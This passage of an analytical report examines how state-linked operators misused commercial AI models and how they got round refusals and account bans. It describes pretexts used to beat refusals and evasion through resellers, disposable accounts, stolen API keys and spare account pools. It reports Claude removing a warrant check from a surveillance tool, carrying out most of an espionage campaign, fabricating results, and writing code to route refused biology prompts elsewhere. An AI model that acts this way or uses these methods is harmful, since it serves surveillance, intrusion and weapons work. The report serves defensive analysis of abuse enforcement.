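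The operator may have learned from the refusal. They went on to use the same excuse for many other requests, including ones about phishing and hidden programs for controlling a web server. Google acknowledges that the questions would have been harmless from a real trainee.

TEMP.Zagros, the Iranian state-sponsored group, also ran into refusals while developing its own malware. It responded with several academic pretexts. Google doesn't say how often these worked, but the group kept using Gemini and eventually asked for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign.

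As in the Takaichi case, the operator came back after a refusal and gave the company better evidence than the refused request had. Even if a cover story misleads the model about the user's purpose, an investigator can still check the server address in the code against known attacks.

Google says it used both cases to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers, but it doesn't report how well the changes worked. Both cases date from 2025, and by May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. When software sends the requests, nobody has to invent a new cover story after each refusal. One research platform sent a rival's model the prompts that Claude would refuse.

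### Where refusals held and where they failed

Refusals worked best when the harm was explicit in the request and the operator couldn't remove it without losing what they wanted. For example, an accusation against a named person is harmful because of the name, and an operator can't ask for a smear campaign plan without mentioning the smear. In these cases, the operator had to accept something weaker or do the work without the model.

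Refusals worked worst on tools and clerical work, because the operator could leave out the purpose and still get a useful answer. Code that collects social media data works the same way whether or not the request mentions dissidents, and a model can improve the writing in a report for the police without any information about the case.

In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes accounts, likely from China, that used ChatGPT to write recruitment emails to American state officials and policy analysts on behalf of a consulting firm. The emails offered well-paid advisory work and moved quickly to a video call. OpenAI thinks this may have been an attempt to recruit sources for a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI reports no refusals, and a legitimate recruiter could have asked for nearly identical emails.

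But stating the purpose openly didn't always lead to a refusal. The Chinese religious-affairs unit told Claude to write from "China's standpoint" and to describe Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, as an "evil cult". Its templates had a section for leverage that officials could use against each person, and its targets included Catholic cardinals and private citizens. Anthropic reports no refusals in this case either. Perhaps the bureaucratic format made the work look like routine research, though a careful reader of the templates would have seen the dossiers' purpose.

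Better training should help with requests like the leverage section and the list of ten citizens, which Claude could have recognised from the text in front of it. Account enforcement still has to handle requests where the operator has left out the purpose, because training can't reveal it.

### Operators who gave up

These cases can't show how often a refusal makes an operator give up. If someone asks for help with a smear campaign, gets a refusal and never returns, they leave only a single request, which could have come from a police officer, a journalist testing the model or a teenager. OpenAI could reconstruct the Takaichi case only because the user came back and described the work.

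Published cases could overstate how often state-linked operators carry on after a refusal. Suppose that 100 operators meet a refusal, 60 give up and 40 carry on. If a company identifies 20 of those who carried on but only two of those who gave up, 91% of its known cases will involve operators who carried on, although the true share is 40%.

The published cases include few careful operators, which creates an error in the other direction. If many careful operators split their tasks well enough to avoid attention, refusals fail more often than the published cases suggest.

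Other operators may never make the request because they expect a refusal. Judging by the templates Anthropic found, the Russian operator in the Central African Republic did most of the planning before sending Claude any prompts. The operator may have been cautious about the model, but the operation may just as easily have always worked this way.

A company could learn more by randomly sampling clearly harmful requests that its model had refused and checking what each account did over the following month. Some users would reword the request, some would split it into smaller requests and others would never mention it again. The company still couldn't tell whether the last group had dropped the project or taken it to another model, unless the campaign later appeared online.

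## What operators did before a ban and how they returned

A ban removes an operator's account, but the operator keeps the code, documents and stolen data that the model has already helped them obtain. Its effect depends on what the operator had finished before the ban and how quickly they can regain access.

### The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack that was well under way when the bans began. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

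The operators chose the targets and built a framework that divided each attack into small technical tasks for Claude. They claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of this tactical work. In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

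Those decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and analysing a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes on the review.

After first detecting the operation, Anthropic spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims where it thought this appropriate. Although that is fairly quick for an investigation of this size, an account banned on the last day would have had time for several more intrusions at the speed of those examples. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaign had been running before mid-September, only that the cover story hid it long enough for it to get started.

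The operators also kept access to some of their victims after the bans. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account, which would normally keep working until the victim found and removed it. Anthropic saw evidence that the group had passed lasting access to other teams after collecting the intelligence it wanted. Those teams may never have used Claude, so a warning was more useful to their victims than a ban.

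The operators also kept their framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building it was the hardest part of the system. The framework connected Claude to ordinary open-source hacking tools through an open standard, so the operators could presumably connect another model to the same tools. Claude had also written detailed notes on each attack, which made it easy to resume work after an interruption such as a ban.

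### Experts' doubts about the report

Security experts criticised the report for giving defenders little they could use. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise (technical traces that let others recognise an attack) and that existing tools could already detect the techniques. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant, Kostas T, who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

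Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. Private sharing helps the recipients but doesn't let anyone else check the claims. Anthropic improved on this by publishing indicators for several of the hacking cases in its September 2026 report.

Other critics doubted how much Claude had done by itself (Ars Technica, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, 2025). Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had to intervene. CyberScoop found at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram at which a person checked Claude's work. The day after publishing its summary, Anthropic corrected the claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second.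 Claude had made thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

Klein conceded that the operation still needed a human operator, but estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. Claude also made up some results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output.

The figure of 80 to 90% is compatible with the criticism because it covers the work done during the attacks, not the building of the framework. It also suggests that the ban mainly deprived the operators of labour. A state could replace that labour by hiring hackers, though perhaps not enough of them for every campaign it wants to run.

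It seems likely that the Chinese state hackers used an American model because it was the best they could get. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought the choice odd, since they could have built something private, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. This is possible, but operators in many later cases also chose American models and went to great lengths to hide.

### What the Russian and Hunan groups took

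The Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, and Anthropic found that it stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. It copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. The group then spent several days taking that system apart and learned who supplied the parts and what product the maker was about to announce. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

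A ban can't recover any of this or remove the group's malware from victims' computers. Some of this malware was designed to block security updates. The group had also scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Anthropic doesn't say whether these jobs needed Claude. If they were ordinary scripts, they would have kept running after the ban until the victims cancelled the tokens.

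The ban deprived the group of the AI agents it had relied on to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. The group now has to rebuild its tools by hand or with another model. It may also have to do so more often, because Anthropic has since published the names of the malware and other traces of the operation, which should help security companies detect more of it.

The Changsha group, in China's Hunan province, targeted roughly fifty organisations. Anthropic says the group took students' personal data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's production systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

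The group's choice of targets makes its purpose hard to interpret. Its automated reconnaissance covered governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, but its hands-on intrusions were mostly against victims inside China. That could mean the operators were practising, or that they had criminal motives as well as an interest in espionage.

The exploits may outlast everything else the group made with Claude. An exploit works until the software's maker fixes the flaw and customers install the patch, even if its author has been banned from Claude. Anthropic doesn't say whether the makers of the affected products have fixed the flaws.

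Target counts are a poor way to compare these three campaigns, because an organisation that the Russian group only considered attacking counts the same as one that lost its entire mail archive.

### Systems that work without the banned model

A ban has even less effect on finished software. Mali's surveillance platform already ran on local models when Anthropic banned the consultant who had built it with Claude, so the ban did not change how it worked. One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and Claude had removed its warrant check at the consultant's request. The platform kept the data indefinitely. It can also recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards and flag people who use encryption or VPNs.

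The ban could still matter when the platform needs repairs or new features. Mobile networks change, and software that intercepts their traffic has to change with them. Since Claude had done most of the engineering, the consultant would have to hire engineers or use a weaker model. A state intelligence service can probably do either, but the work may take longer and cost more.

The weapons cell in northern Yemen, which Anthropic does not link to any government, was less prepared to work without Claude. It was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range above 2,000 kilometres and a further set of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It divided the work among several instances of Claude, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

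By the time of the ban, the cell had built an offline simulator that needed neither Claude nor commercial engineering software such as MATLAB, so it can keep testing guidance software on its own computers. But a simulator may only show that a rocket misses, and someone still has to work out why. The cell had gone back to Claude for this kind of help within hours of its failed field test, and the ban took that help away.

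### How long operators had before a ban

The published cases contain few dates, and most give only a rough idea of how long misuse lasted. The freelance Russian team started its drone swarm project in mid-May 2026. Anthropic's report covers activity up to August, so the team had at most about three and a half months before the ban. In that time it wrote the coordination software, trained a system to recognise targets and loaded code onto real circuit boards.

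The Bangladeshi fake-news operator used 29 accounts to produce at least 1,500 headlines. The operator's software produced 15 headlines at a time, so it must have run at least 100 times, an average of more than three runs per account. Anthropic may have been closing the accounts quickly, or the operator may have switched accounts before anyone noticed them. In either case, the operation lasted much longer than its average account.

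Criminal cases suggest that hackers need little time. One group that Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters criminals collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A state group with the same tools could presumably work as fast, although it might go slowly to avoid notice.

Whether a ban comes early depends on what the operator is doing. A ban after three weeks would be early if the operator were building a national surveillance system, but far too late to stop one from emptying a company's databases. To counter hacking, an AI company needs software that can stop an attack within hours, even if the full investigation takes ten days. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it was developing early detection systems for autonomous attacks.

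### Resellers, disposable accounts and stolen keys

A banned operator can return to the same model by opening another account or using somebody else's. Resellers make it easy to use somebody else's. Their software sends each customer's request through whichever account is available and returns the answer. When the AI company bans one account, the reseller switches to another, and the customer may not notice.

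Reselling also weakens the main advantage of account enforcement, which is that investigators can read an account's history. The reseller account used to produce the orthopoxvirus grant application exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude over a few days. A history like this mixes requests from unrelated customers, such as virus research and homework. One customer's requests may also be spread over many accounts, so no single account contains the whole project.

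Disposable accounts are a simpler way to separate the requests. An operator signs up with a temporary email address, does a little work and abandons the account before the company has seen enough to act. Software can automate the sign-up, including the puzzles and text-message codes meant to block it. The account may cost almost nothing if the operator uses a free trial.

Stolen API keys let an operator use somebody else's identity. Companies accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps and websites, where thieves constantly search for them. Malware can also take keys from a victim's computer. Brokers then sell them, often to resellers, who use each key until it stops working. Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives the thief something to sell, computing paid for by the victim, and cover, because the activity appears under the victim's name.

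An operator using a stolen key is hard to ban, because the ban falls on the key's owner. Cancelling the key and warning its owner is fairer, but the company must first recognise that two different people are using it. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google's September 2026 tracker also found attackers stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing.

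Buying from this market is also risky for the operator. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, which Anthropic does not link to any state, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also used its software to steal customers' Anthropic passwords, which it sold to other resellers. A state hacker who used such a service would get a worse model and might reveal their plans to criminals.

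### Operators who came back or planned for bans

The table lists the main cases of operators who returned after a ban or arranged their access so that a ban would matter less. Some of these operators are private companies, which are relevant because a state could also use their methods.

| Operator | Link to a state | How it got access | What happened after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM-2035, an influence operation | Likely linked to Iran | New ChatGPT accounts | Returned within ten months |
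| Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing firm | Private; promoted the Philippine president | New ChatGPT accounts | Tried several times to return |
| ScopeCreep malware developers | None reported | A new ChatGPT account for each conversation | No return reported |
| UNC6201, a hacking group | China-linked, according to Google | Tried to automate sign-up | Not reported |
| UNC5673, a hacking group | China-linked, according to Google | Pooled accounts at three companies | Not reported |
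| Alibaba | Private company | Thousands of fraudulent accounts | Moved quickly to a second pool |
| Platform for virologists | Private operator; users at civilian and military institutions | Resellers and fake accounts | Returned within days |

The developers of the Windows malware ScopeCreep planned for bans most thoroughly. They spoke Russian, but OpenAI did not link them to any state. According to OpenAI's June 2025 report, they used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement to their code, then abandoned it and opened another. Banning an abandoned account would not have disrupted their work.

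Although the malware developers used new accounts each time, OpenAI caught them with software that looks for hacking across all accounts. They kept working on the same project and pasted in code and error messages that revealed the servers controlling their malware. The malware was disguised as a tool for video gamers, and OpenAI worked with the site hosting it to take it down. Some copies had already reached the public, although OpenAI found no sign of wide distribution. Removing the download probably protected people more than banning the accounts did.

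Google's findings from May 2026 suggest that state-linked hackers want similar protection on a larger scale. The sign-up program that UNC6201 tried to use also cancels each premium account immediately, apparently to exploit free trials. UNC5673, which pooled its accounts, mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia. Google Threat Intelligence Group says methods like these protect attackers from bans and let them share costs. It doesn't say how many accounts the groups obtained or how long they kept them.

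STORM-2035 is the clearest example of a likely state-linked operator returning after a ban. OpenAI first banned it in August 2024 and reported its return in June 2025. The operators again wrote prompts in Persian and posed as residents of countries such as Britain and the United States, but kept their projects more separate. Their earlier ChatGPT material had appeared on websites, Instagram and X, while the new posts appeared only on X, where they typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes. The ban may have reduced the operation, or the operators may have hidden the rest of it better. OpenAI's October 2025 report lists another influence operation, "Stop News", as a repeat offender.

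Alibaba's distillation campaign shows how a well-funded organisation can get around a ban. Its first pool contained nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to look like ordinary customers. After Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Some accounts had also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Alibaba probably shared a supplier with these competitors, and a government agency could hire that supplier too.

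In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the platform for virologists and worked with partners to take down the networks that had carried its traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The operator also built an automated test to check that sensitive biology questions went to other companies' models. The test submitted prompts that Claude would normally reject, and failed if the platform sent any of them to Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the operator had described the problem as excessive refusals.

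Meanwhile, the chikungunya research continued despite the filters and the bans, although the filters had kept the most sensitive requests away from Claude. Claude helped edit the results, which now described the changes to the virus as losses of function instead of gains. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it was still banning accounts connected to the platform.

### How much access a ban takes away

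A simple calculation shows why replacing accounts quickly is so effective. Suppose an account lasts T days before a ban, and the operator then needs R days to replace it. Each cycle takes T + R days, and the operator has access for T of them, so the share of time with access is

A = T / (T + R)

If the operator has n accounts and the company bans them independently, the chance that at least one works at any given moment is

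1 − (1 − A)ⁿ

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers.

| Situation | Share of time with access |
|---|---|
| One account that lasts 30 days and takes 3 days to replace | 91% |
| One account that lasts 3 days and takes 3 days to replace | 50% |
| Five of these short-lived accounts, with independent bans | 97% |
| The same five accounts, with simultaneous bans | 50% |

Finding accounts ten times faster reduces a single-account operator's access from 91% to 50% of the time. But an operator with five accounts would still have access about 97% of the time, because each account is unavailable half the time and the chance that all five are unavailable at once is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the company bans all five on the same day, the operator has no access for the three days it takes to get a replacement.

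This is a good reason to ban whole organisations and every account connected to them. When Anthropic investigates resellers' accounts, it tries to identify the organisation behind the traffic before acting, instead of banning each account separately. But the investigation takes time, and the company may have to leave known accounts open while it looks for the others. Leaving them open may be acceptable when the user is a propagandist with no readers, but it usually isn't when hackers are inside a government network. This may be why Anthropic banned the Chinese group's accounts one by one as it found them.

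A simultaneous ban also has to include the spare accounts. Alibaba had a second pool ready, so its R was close to zero, and the formula then gives nearly 100% access however quickly the bans come. Faster bans only raise such an operator's costs. To keep one account running, it uses up about 120 accounts a year if each lasts three days, and 730 if each lasts half a day. A small contractor might find that too expensive, but Alibaba could afford thousands of accounts, and so could most intelligence services.

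The term "organisation" can also be misleading, because an organisation may have only one member. The Iranian malware developer had 16 of these, and banning one would have been no different from banning a single account, so the company has to find the person behind them.

### Recognising the same operator again

A company that recognises a returning operator from their behaviour can shorten T without investigating from the beginning. In the invented example, if each new account lasts half a day instead of three days, and a replacement still takes three days, access through one account falls from 50% to 14%. Access through five independent accounts falls from 97% to 54%.

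Operators can change some habits more easily than others. The Bangladeshi operator could get past a detector that looks for 15 headlines by asking for 16. A malware developer can't easily change an entire program between conversations, which is probably why single-use accounts didn't protect the people behind ScopeCreep. Network connections can also reveal a reseller. Anthropic traced logins for the orthopoxvirus account to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. Google recommends that AI companies look for the networks behind services that pool accounts.

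Companies can also try to increase R, the time an operator takes to replace a banned account. Anthropic can require suspected resellers and users from unsupported countries to verify their identity, which makes each replacement slower and more expensive. If R rises from three days to 30 while accounts still last three days, the access of an operator using one account at a time falls to 9% of the time. This works only if operators don't already have verified accounts in reserve.

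Sharing information between companies has the same effect as banning several accounts together. Suppose an operator can use either of two companies' models, each of which is available half the time. If the bans are independent, the operator has access to at least one model 75% of the time. If the companies share what they find and ban the operator on the same day, it has access only 50% of the time. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the repeat offender in Kenya helped in this way.

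However, sharing information helps only if every company with a useful model takes part. Anthropic told other affected AI companies about the virology platform, but the operator could still send questions to whichever model was most permissive. The calculation also doesn't apply to an operator who is satisfied with running an open-weight model on their own computer.

The share of harm an operator does can also differ from the share of time it has access. An account that lasts three days is long enough for a three-hour intrusion. The Bangladeshi operator scheduled videos a month ahead, so viewers would not have noticed a short gap in access to Claude. Interruptions do the most damage to operators who need the model every day and can't prepare its answers in advance, such as the Iranian provincial unit that used Claude as its engineering department and the recruiter who needed live translation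 to talk to people in Syria.
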